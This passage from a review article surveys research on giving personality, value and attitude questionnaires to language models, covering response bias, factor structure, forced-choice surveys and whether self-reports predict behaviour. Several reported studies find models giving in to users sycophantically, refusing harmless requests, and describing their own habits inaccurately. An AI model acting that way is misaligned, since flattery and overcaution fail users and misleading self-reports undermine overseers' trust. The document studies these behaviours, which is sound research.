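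For each prompt, the researchers read the model's probabilities for the five answers, then measured the distance between the probabilities under different prompts. The distance is the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. For example, moving 30% of the probability from 3 to 5 gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. On the BFI-44, the probabilities under equivalent prompts were on average 0.50 to 1.05 steps apart, depending on the model. For comparison, people's trait scores on the same inventory have standard deviations of 0.66 to 0.90, although shifts on single items can partly cancel out in a trait score.

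In most models, changes to the instructions and the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. Even in the largest models, these four irrelevant components together explained more of the variation on some items than the choice of persona did. This comparison is somewhat harsh because it sets four sources of variation against one, and because the personas came from a general collection and may contain little information about the Big Five traits. Still, the small effect of rewording items suggests that the loss of a memorised sentence is not the main cause of the models' instability.

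### Do the five traits appear?

Even without response bias, a Big Five score would make sense only if models' answers varied along five separate traits. Psychologists check this with *factor analysis*, which looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many items. An item's *loading* is the strength and direction of its relation to a factor. In a good Big Five inventory, each item loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the other four, and reverse-keyed items have loadings of the opposite sign.

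Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, first tested for response bias by comparing three models with 1,015,342 people on a 50-item inventory. Their measure of agreement equals twice the bias *b* defined above. People averaged close to zero, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of people, which is unusual but not statistically significant.

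They then gave the models the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI-44. Without personas, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, so each model answered as 100 personas with descriptions such as "I love to hike." None of the models reproduced the five clear groups of items found in people's answers, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward- and reverse-keyed items.

The researchers also tested how well specific structures fitted the answers. The table shows the comparative fit index when each item had its own prompt. An index of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0.95 is a common minimum.

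| Respondents | Alpha | One factor per trait | Three narrower factors per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The fit is poor for all three models, even though their alphas alone would suggest that the test works. Sühr and colleagues argue that alpha cannot be interpreted as reliability when the structure behind it does not fit. The fit for people's answers is also below 0.95, though the human figure in the last column comes from a different inventory. When the BFI-2's developers allowed for a general tendency to agree, the fit for people became acceptable or nearly so, but the same calculation did not reach a solution for the language models. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 100 questionnaires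 per model, and all three models are now old.

A poor fit undermines comparisons between models and people. These comparisons require *measurement invariance*, meaning that the same trait level leads to the same answers in both groups. Without it, saying that a model is one standard deviation more conscientious than the average person has no clear meaning, even if the difference is calculated correctly.

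Zierahn and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, treating each model as one respondent, as Meyer and colleagues did. They first assessed whether the items in five Big Five inventories suited language models. Items adapted for models could reach an adequate standard, but the original human items did not. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Two traits that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance (0.92² ≈ 0.85), so they can hardly count as separate.

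The 3% is compatible with the bias shares of 81% to 90% because the percentages refer to different totals. Zierahn and colleagues report the share of all variation that lies between models, while Meyer and colleagues report the share of between-model variation that is bias.

The merged traits may reflect one general difference between models, such as how favourably each describes itself. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction tuning shifts scores towards desirable traits, which would fit this explanation because models differ in how much tuning they have had. If models differ only in how flattering their answers are, their scores on extraversion and conscientiousness will rise and fall together, even if every model can reproduce the five-factor theory, which treats the two as separate traits.

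The problem also appears outside the Big Five. Münker's *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* gave six models a questionnaire about four styles of humour, and none of the models reproduced the four styles.

### Differences that are not bias

Models can still differ in ways that response bias cannot explain. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had 10 open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting, concrete or moral they are, and collected 74.9 million ratings. They split each rating into an overall average, a component for the word shared across models, the model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, a component specific to that model and word, and noise.

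Differences in how the models rated particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for a word's pleasantness to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's unusual ratings on one quality were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other qualities than from other models' unusual ratings. This is good evidence of stable differences in content. Published human ratings exist for many of these words, but recalling the same ratings would make the models more alike. A tendency to rate particular words as exciting is far from a personality trait, and Kriegmair and Wulff did not test whether the differences affect the models' behavior.

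Questions written for language models may also reveal more structure than human inventories do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 300 items about habits such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers, and found five factors that replicated well. Models' self-reports can therefore have structure even when the Big Five fails.

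### One model playing many people

The human structure appears much more clearly when one model plays many people. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) gave models the Big Five answers of 816 real people and had the models fill in nine other questionnaires as each person. The correlations between questionnaires closely followed the human ones (R² above 0.89), more closely than predictions based on how similar the questions were in meaning. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 played 2,000 invented people and its answers showed a clear Big Five structure. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), personas' extraversion scores on two inventories correlated above 0.94. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the answers that models gave to the BFI-44 as personas had average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86, about the same as people's.

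The model of trait and bias helps explain the contrast. Suppose one language model plays 100 people and has a bias of 0.75 in every role. The bias raises all 100 forward and reverse averages by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the correlation between them. The descriptions of the people create large differences in the trait, so the answers can have a human-like structure even if the model is heavily biased. When 56 models each answer as themselves, there are no descriptions to create trait differences, and each model has its own bias.

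This also explains why validity evidence from simulated respondents does not carry over to comparisons between models. However, using personas does not guarantee the human structure. Sühr and colleagues did not find it with 100 personas, and they suggest that the models in more successful studies may have been better at simulating people, or that a longer inventory may have worked better.

### Forced choices about politics

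Attitude surveys are also difficult because a model may decline to take a position. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studied the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option, and the test places them on one scale from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models used prompts designed to make the model pick an option.

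Röttger and colleagues first offered the four options to 10 models without requiring them to choose one. Three of the four GPT models and Zephyr never did, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, chose one only 75.8% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. Only 6 were refusals to answer. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides, so a test that discards such replies leaves out the position the models took most often.

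Insisting on an answer affected models very differently. GPT-3.5 usually complied, and one version complied more often when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned such consequences. GPT-4 almost never complied. A study that forces answers can therefore end up describing the models that comply most readily.

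The wording of the request also affected the answers. When asked how it "perceives" each proposition, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale, where negative scores mean left and libertarian respectively. When told to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. The propositions stayed the same throughout, so a stored answer to each one would not have changed in this way.

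The researchers then had the same two models write about the propositions, for instance in a blog post, while still telling them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in writing. Mistral did so on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

This one-sidedness suggests a response bias, either towards agreement in the multiple-choice format or towards disagreement in the written one. It can also look like a change of ideology, since about two thirds of the changes that affected the economic scale moved the models to the right. But every change was from agreement to disagreement, so a model moved to the right only on propositions where agreement counts as left-wing. The direction of the shift therefore depended on how those propositions were worded, just as a biased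 model's extraversion score depends on the share of reverse-keyed items.

These last two experiments covered only two models, which the researchers chose because they complied most often, and both are now several generations old. The effects may differ in size for current models, but researchers still have to decide how to handle a model that refuses to answer.

### Cultural values and the neutral option

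Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar effects in surveys of cultural values. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between 15 countries. The order of the options could therefore make a model appear closer to one country than to another.

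Replacing a questionnaire with a more realistic task does not by itself remove format effects. In one such task, the models judged pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models explained their reasoning before giving a rating, their preferences changed significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues' clearest example concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs, using either a four-point scale that required a preference or a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale, but on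 the five-point scale it chose "No preference" for every pair, which gave each country a score of exactly 0.50.

The neutral answers do not prove that GPT-4o treats all lives equally. It may have learned in training that a neutral answer is the proper one, in which case a forced choice could reveal a slight preference that the neutral option hides. Khan and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so a simple tendency to favour the country named first cannot easily explain the ranking. But a forced choice shows only which option a model prefers when it has to choose, not how strong the preference is or whether it would appear when a user asks for help with an ordinary decision.

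Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers test models in settings that resemble how people use them, and limit their claims to the settings they tested. Someone worried about political bias in AI-written articles, for example, needs evidence from articles the model writes. Forced choices are also relevant if a model has to rank patients or job applicants with no option to abstain.

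## Whether test scores predict behaviour

Predictive validity, or how well scores predict behaviour outside the test, is the hardest kind of evidence for a model to produce by recalling its training data. Knowing the scoring key is little help when a model has to write a reference letter or answer a user who disagrees, especially in a new conversation, where it cannot see its questionnaire answers.

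### The limits of a behavioural test

Behavioural evidence also has weaknesses. Researchers often borrow behavioural tasks from psychology, and a model's training data may describe a famous task as thoroughly as a famous questionnaire. A model that recognises a conformity experiment may stick to its opinion for that reason alone. A persona prompt can also create a link between scores and behaviour by shaping both.

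Even a real trait predicts single acts poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* cites human research in which the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20, so the trait accounts for only about 4% of the variation (0.20²). Traits do better when researchers average over many acts. If each act correlates *r* with the trait and *ρ* with every other act, the average of *n* acts correlates with the trait at

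*r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If each act correlates 0.20 with the trait and 0.10 with every other act, the average of 20 acts would correlate 0.53 with the trait. A study with one task per trait may therefore find almost no correlation between test scores and behaviour, even if the questionnaire is valid.

A researcher needs about 194 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 at the usual significance level. With 16 models as respondents, an observed correlation of 0.20 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.63.

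### Personality scores and psychological tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared the questionnaire answers of 12 instruction-tuned models with their behaviour. (Pengrui Han, the lead author, is not the Han who led the contamination study.) The models took the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, and then did four tasks:

- In the Columbia Card Task, a test of risk-taking, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
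- In a text version of the Implicit Association Test, it pairs names typical of different social groups with positive or negative words, which gives a measure of stereotyping.
- In an honesty task, it answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice. The researchers measured how well its confidence matched its accuracy and whether the two ratings agreed.
- In a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing view and answers again.

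Each model completed the full procedure 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts (general instructions that precede a conversation) and three temperatures. The researchers then tested whether runs with higher trait scores also showed the behaviour that human research associates with the trait.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, well above the 5% expected by chance, but only 52% of these went in the same direction as in humans. Across all links, the share matching the human direction ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. The larger models did somewhat better, with 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. A model that used the published findings to decide how to act would have matched the human direction much more often.

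The design made it unlikely that trait scores would predict anything, however, because the runs differed only in settings such as temperature. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues later used similar settings in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* and checked whether the same settings produced the same trait scores twice. For openness, the correlation between the two occasions was 0.01. With reliability that low, openness scores could not be expected to correlate above √0.01 = 0.10 even with perfectly measured behaviour. The lack of a correlation across runs of one model also doesn't show whether a more agreeable model behaves differently from a less agreeable one.

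A second experiment avoids the problem of small differences. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and calculated how well self-reports and behaviour predicted which runs had received the instruction. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had received it by at least 37. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 0.95 to 1.38, depending on the style of prompt. An instruction to show self-regulation raised the self-regulation score but had no significant effect on risk-taking. The instructions therefore changed the questionnaire answers much more than the behaviour. But sycophancy may be a poor test of agreeableness, since a kind adviser can still keep to an opinion about a moral dilemma.

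Han and colleagues argued that contamination, meaning prior exposure to the questionnaires and tasks, does not by itself make a model's answers consistent with its behaviour. This is a fair defence of their main finding, because if the models had known the human results, their scores would have looked more predictive. It does not explain why the scores failed to predict behaviour, and one possible reason is still that the models recalled the questionnaire.

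### Sexism, racism and moral advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) treated each of 17 models as one respondent in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* The models took the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and established tests of sexism and racism. They then did tasks closer to ordinary use: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and giving advice on 227 moral dilemmas.

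The test scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. Sexism correlated 0.47 with racism, benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need protection) correlated 0.43 with respect for authority, and hostile sexism correlated −0.37 with fairness. With 17 models these figures are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the 0.47 correlation runs from about −0.01 to 0.78.

The test scores did not predict behaviour. Across the 16 models that could do the tasks, the correlation between test scores and task results was weakly positive or negative for every construct, and negative for sexism and racism. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism test, but the letters it wrote scored highest for stereotyped language.

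Random variation between runs explains little of this. Jung and colleagues ran each model five times, and the averages and standard deviations they report imply a reliability of about 0.83 for the letters and 0.99 for the housing advice. It is less certain that these tasks measure sexism and racism well.

The letter score uses five word lists, including one of "communal" words such as "warm" and "caring", which human letter writers use more for women. For each list, the researchers divided the odds of finding its words in letters for one sex by the odds for the other, so that a ratio above 1 means stereotyped use. They then averaged the five ratios. But the published communal list includes "her" and "him" and leaves out "his", so the score counts "her work" but not "his work" as communal language.

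Suppose two letters of 300 words each contain 10 ordinary communal words. The woman's letter also contains "her" 12 times, and the man's contains "him" twice. Counting these pronouns as communal gives a ratio of (22/278)/(12/288) = 1.90. If the other four ratios are 1, the overall score is 1.18, although neither letter contains a stereotype. The models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, so pronouns could account for a noticeable part of their scores, and differences in how often models use them could affect the ranking.

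For the housing task, the models chose five neighbourhoods from a list of 20 in each of ten American cities. The score is the gap between the neighbourhoods chosen for white and Black users on an index of local income, employment and similar conditions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap grew steadily with model size, from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 3.21 at 72 billion. Jung and colleagues noticed that larger models within a family tended to show more bias in the task and less on the test.

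A possible reason is that small models have too little information about the neighbourhoods to steer anyone towards or away from them. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had almost no gap. If larger models also reject racist statements more reliably, size alone could produce the negative correlation. The steering would harm Black users whatever its cause, and the racism test would still have failed to predict it.

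Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training, while a request for a letter does not. This could happen even if a model had never seen the test. They also reworded all the items, and most models kept their answers about as consistently as 144 people did. Memory of the published sentences is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between test scores and behaviour.

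The models' moral advice varied less, which made differences between them harder to predict from test scores. GPT-4o judged whether each piece of advice supported the moral concern at stake, and its judgements matched human ones in 88% of a sample of 100. The share of relevant dilemmas in which the advice supported authority ranged only from 23% to 34% across the models.

### The replies a model is likely to give

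In their study of rewritten questionnaires, Song, Choi and colleagues also compared models' questionnaire scores with their everyday replies, for the same values and traits. They used 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, online forums and an advice column, each with five possible replies. Earlier, 681 people had rated how closely these replies matched their own thinking and had filled in short questionnaires on values and personality. A reply counted as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with it (a correlation of at least 0.30).

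The researchers calculated the probability that each of the eight open models assigned to the existing replies, instead of having the models write their own. For each reply, they added the logarithms of the probabilities of all its tokens. To score a value, they averaged these sums over the replies that express it, first within each question and then across questions. This gave each model a ranking of ten values and another of five traits, which the researchers compared with the rankings from questionnaires.

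| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two values questionnaires (PVQ-40 and PVQ-21) | 0.74 |
| Two Big Five questionnaires (BFI-44 and BFI-10) | 0.77 |
| Everyday replies and PVQ-40 | 0.31 |
| Everyday replies and PVQ-21 | 0.28 |
| Everyday replies and BFI-44 | 0.26 |
| Everyday replies and BFI-10 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agreed with one another far better than with the replies. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, similar methods agreed but different methods did not. The averages combine very different results for individual models. Qwen2.5-72B had correlations of 0.64 to 0.90 in all four comparisons with replies, while Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of −0.80 in one of them. These correlations compare rankings of only five traits, so they can change a great deal when two traits swap places.

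Song, Choi and colleagues also checked whether people's questionnaire answers predict which of these replies they identify with. They used four fifths of the participants to work out which replies express which values, then tested the result on the rest. People did identify more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles. A model's low correlation therefore cannot be explained by saying that the replies are unrelated to the questionnaires.

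The method of scoring may still make the models look less consistent than they are. Adding log probabilities penalises long replies, and the score for each value comes from a different set of questions. A value whose replies are short and predictable will therefore rank high regardless of what the model tends to favour. The gap between the two kinds of correlation remained when the researchers adjusted for length, but their adjustment does not remove differences between topics.

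### Personas that change answers but not advice

Their experiment with personas largely avoids this problem because it compares the probability of the same reply with and without a persona, so the effects of length and topic cancel out. The researchers gave seven of the models eight demographic personas and compared the resulting changes in their value profiles with real group differences in the European Social Survey. In the table, 1 means that a model's values changed in the same direction as the human differences, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite direction.

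| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Everyday replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

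On the questionnaires, the models' answers mostly shifted in the same direction as the human differences, but the shifts were about three to three and a half times as large, when each was measured against the spread of its own value profile. The probabilities of everyday replies changed about half as much as the questionnaire answers, but these changes showed no overall relation to the human differences.

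The figures for replies come in nearly opposite pairs, such as −0.59 for men and 0.62 for women. This could happen if every persona prompt shifted the probabilities in the same direction. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so a common shift would resemble one group's differences and oppose the other's by about the same amount. Giving the model any persona may therefore have affected its replies more than which persona it was given. Comparing the male and female personas directly would remove the common shift and might reveal a smaller effect in the same direction as the difference between real men and women.

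These results fit the view that the questionnaires measured what the models had learned about groups. A model that has learned that older people tend to value tradition can give the expected rating when asked to answer as an 80-year-old. That rating could come from recall or inference. If the persona had made the model adopt older people's priorities more broadly, its advice should also have become more likely to reflect them.

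However, nobody wrote the five replies with an 80-year-old in mind, and a model writing freely might have produced something different. The social media posts in Serapio-García and colleagues' study showed that a persona can affect free writing when it describes a trait directly. Song, Choi and colleagues tested only demographic labels, from which the model has to infer values. Their results are strong evidence against using questionnaire answers to show that a demographic persona changes everyday advice, but they do not show that role-play never affects behaviour.

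### Asking about a specific intention

The main reply to these negative results is that researchers asked the wrong questions. A person's extraversion is a poor predictor of whether they will go running tomorrow, and whether they say they intend to is a much better one. According to the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, intentions lead to behaviour and depend on the person's attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Questions based on the theory specify a particular action, its target, the context and the time. In people, intentions measured this way have a correlation of about 0.47 with behaviour.

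Kocielnik and colleagues adapted the theory to language models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (NeurIPS 2026). They gave 11 models much the same four tasks as in *The Personality Illusion*. Before the card task, for example, a model rated statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully". Each questionnaire had two versions, which asked about contrasting policies. For the card task, these were avoiding losses and seeking gains. For the sycophancy task, they were judging independently and deferring when uncertain. The two versions and 27 combinations of settings gave 54 observations per model and task.

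When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated 0.40 on average with behaviour on three tasks: risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour under the same conditions, and their best correlations on these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. Of the 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task in individual models, 3 were statistically significant, fewer than expected by chance, and 2 of those contradicted the theory. Unreliable answers may partly explain this failure, as they may in the earlier study.

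The figure of 0.40 measures something different from the similar human figure. Studies of people measure whether those with stronger intentions act on them more often. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated correlations within each model, across settings and the two versions of the questionnaire. They scored behaviour by how well it matched whichever policy the questionnaire asked about, so much of the correlation can come from a single difference between the two versions.

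The sycophancy task illustrates this. The percentages below are averages across the models, but the endorsement ratings (from 1 to 7) are invented.

| Policy in the questionnaire | Endorsement | Gave in, same conversation | Match with policy | Gave in, separate conversation | Match with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge independently | 6 | 0% | 1.00 | 55% | 0.45 |
| Defer when uncertain | 4 | 43% | 0.43 | 55% | 0.55 |

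In the same conversation, the policy with the higher endorsement also has the better match, so the correlation is positive. It would be positive even if endorsement and behaviour were unrelated among runs with the same version. The study's plots show this kind of pattern for every task except the card game, with two separate clusters of points, one per version.

Kocielnik and colleagues also tested whether larger changes in intention between the two versions went with larger changes in behaviour. The correlation was −0.02 for sycophancy but 0.46 for the card task, higher than the 0.22 in the main analysis. The card task is therefore the study's best evidence that behaviour varies with the strength of an intention. This check does not work for honesty, because the two honesty policies, well-calibrated confidence and stable confidence, are not opposites.

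### Priming or a common cause

A model's answers to a questionnaire can match its behaviour for two reasons. One is *priming*, in which the questionnaire and the model's replies stay in the conversation and influence what it does next. The other is a *common cause*, in which something outside the conversation, such as training, shapes both the answers and the behaviour. Only a common cause would let a researcher use the answers to predict what the model will do in conversations that don't include the questionnaire.

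To separate these explanations, the researchers repeated everything with the questionnaire and the task in different conversations. Answers in one conversation cannot prime responses in the other, but a common cause should still produce a correlation.

| Task | Questionnaire measure | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
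| Card task | intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the link between test scores and behaviour disappeared. Models described their intentions similarly in both designs, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two occasions, so unstable answers are not the main reason. But the models almost never gave in to the user after a questionnaire about independent judgement, and gave in 55% of the time without a questionnaire. A safety test that measured sycophancy after questions about it in the same conversation would have made these models look far more independent than they normally were.

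Priming also strongly affected the card task. Models turned over 8.9 cards on average without a questionnaire, 8.1 after questions about avoiding losses and 18.9 after questions about seeking gains. Even the Big Five Inventory, which mentions neither cards nor disagreement, raised the number of cards to 13.2 and cut sycophancy to 17%. Filling in a personality test therefore changes the behaviour that the test is supposed to predict, even though the researchers never told the models to be consistent.

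The honesty result is the most likely to reflect a common cause of answers and behaviour, but it depends on a few models. In separate conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven of the other eight models had correlations of 0.15 or less. Over all tasks together, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had a clearly positive correlation. The separate conversations also shared a system prompt, which could have influenced both answers and behaviour, so the correlations that remain may partly reflect that prompt rather than a stable disposition.

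On implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to be unbiased went with more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias fail or backfire, but the scoring may offer a simpler explanation. The models endorsed unbiased sorting more than intuitive sorting, but showed nearly the same stereotypes after both questionnaires. Their behaviour therefore matched intuitive sorting, which they endorsed less, and this makes the correlation negative. When the researchers compared changes in intention with changes in bias, the correlation was 0.16. The results are good evidence that stated intentions did little to reduce the bias, but weak evidence that they increased it.

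A persona can make a chatbot describe itself more consistently without making that description predict its choices. The researchers gave the models 30 character descriptions, which made the self-reports much more repeatable. The correlation between openness scores on two occasions, for example, rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But in separate conversations, sycophancy still correlated only 0.09 with intention, and the honesty correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. None of the nine models that had lacked a clear link gained one.

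All of these correlations are within models, but a company choosing between two models needs to know how they differ. The Big Five did slightly better at predicting differences between models. Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as theory predicts (a standardised coefficient of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match). But this was one of eight such comparisons, with only 11 models. Another significant one, between openness and implicit bias, went against the theory.

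### Why the scores fail to predict

Recall is one possible reason for the gap between scores and behaviour, because a model could take its questionnaire answers from stored knowledge that it does not use in the tasks. But the gap also appears where there is little to recall. Kocielnik and colleagues wrote their intention questions for these tasks, and the link with sycophancy still vanished across conversations. Contreras found a gap with an inventory written for language models. Safety training and a tendency to give admired answers would produce the same gap without the model remembering a test. The failure to predict behaviour is therefore evidence against treating the scores as measures of traits, but it does not show that recall causes the gap.

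Another possibility is that researchers measured the wrong construct. This explains well why the Big Five gave weak results on single tasks, since broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. It works less well for the comparison with everyday replies, which measured the same values and traits in the tests and the replies and averaged over many questions. It also cannot explain why a question about sycophancy predicted sycophantic behaviour in the same conversation but not when the two were in separate conversations.

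Poor behavioural measures probably make the gap between test scores and behaviour look larger or less regular than it is. The pronouns in the letter scores, the effect of topic on reply probabilities and the small differences in moral advice all make a real link harder to find. We can judge how much this matters only by checking whether several measures of the same behaviour agree, and none of the four studies measured sexism or sycophancy in more than one way. But measurement error cannot easily explain why sycophancy fell from 55% to 17% after an unrelated questionnaire.

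Despite that change, models can differ reliably in how often they give in to users, at least when the surrounding conversation is similar. In separate conversations, the models' average rates of sycophancy ranked them very consistently across personas (an intraclass correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect consistency), although differences between models made up only about 16% of the variation in single results. The questionnaires did not capture these differences. A claim that one model is more sycophantic than another is incomplete without the conditions in which it holds.

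## Designing tests whose results a model cannot recall

A model cannot recall a questionnaire written after its training ended. New questions therefore rule out recall as an explanation for a model's score, but the score may still predict the model's behavior poorly.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras wrote 300 new items because earlier failures to predict behaviour could have meant either that models' answers about themselves were uninformative or that the Big Five were the wrong traits for a chatbot. The new items concern habits in which chatbots are known to differ, such as agreeing with users or refusing harmless requests. Of these, 240 are statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and about half of the statements are reverse-keyed. The other 60 items each describe a situation and offer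 four possible replies.

The items describe what a model tends to do and avoid words such as "feel" and "enjoy". They also avoid "always" and "never", which draw the same answer from every model. Models also uniformly deny doing something "unnecessarily", so the item on refusals describes declining requests that others might find acceptable.

In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times in separate conversations. Contreras ran a factor analysis on half of the runs, checked it on the other half, and kept 100 of the 240 statements, grouped into five factors. The factors' alphas ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. The factors mostly remained when Contreras left out one developer's models at a time, although the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

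The models also answered 20 everyday requests five times each, which gave 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities, and three AI models rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
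| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges agreed fairly well, so the replies differed in ways that observers could see, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly reflected those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Unreliable ratings cannot explain the result for guardedness, because the reliabilities of the human ratings (0.62) and the self-reports (0.975) would have allowed a correlation of up to √(0.62 × 0.975) = 0.78.

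For verbosity, the human ratings were less reliable (0.31), which limited the correlation to 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.40, or 71% of that limit. Verbosity is the only factor on which models' self-descriptions may have been fairly accurate, but the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted the number of words in the replies (0.12).

### What new items leave in place

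The models could not have memorised a scoring key for this questionnaire, but they could still have learned how an assistant should describe itself. Developers train models to be helpful and careful, and people write a great deal about whether chatbots succeed. A model can draw on this when it rates a sentence it has never seen. For example, average deference scores ranged only from 1.01 to 1.98 on the five-point scale, so every model rejected the description of itself as deferential. Contreras suggests that later training shapes what models write about themselves without making it match what they do. Models may also lack information about their own habits, and the study does not distinguish between these explanations.

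The format of the questions also matters. The rated statements and the four-option situations covered the same 12 topics, but the model rankings they produced were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. These two kinds of self-report therefore cannot both be good measures of the same habit.

A correlation of 0.09 would not be unusual for people. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a 2020 review by Dang, King and Inzlicht in which people's self-reports and behavioural measures of the same construct correlated at about 0 to 0.20. But Contreras averaged ratings over many replies, which should have raised the correlation.

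The result for caution is also less settled than the table suggests. Only four of the 20 requests were meant to invite caution. For those four, the correlation between self-reported and rated guardedness was 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. Each model had only six to nine ratings on these requests, so the correlation may be due to chance, but it may equally mean that the other 16 requests gave models little reason to be cautious.

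### Why agreement with AI judges can mislead

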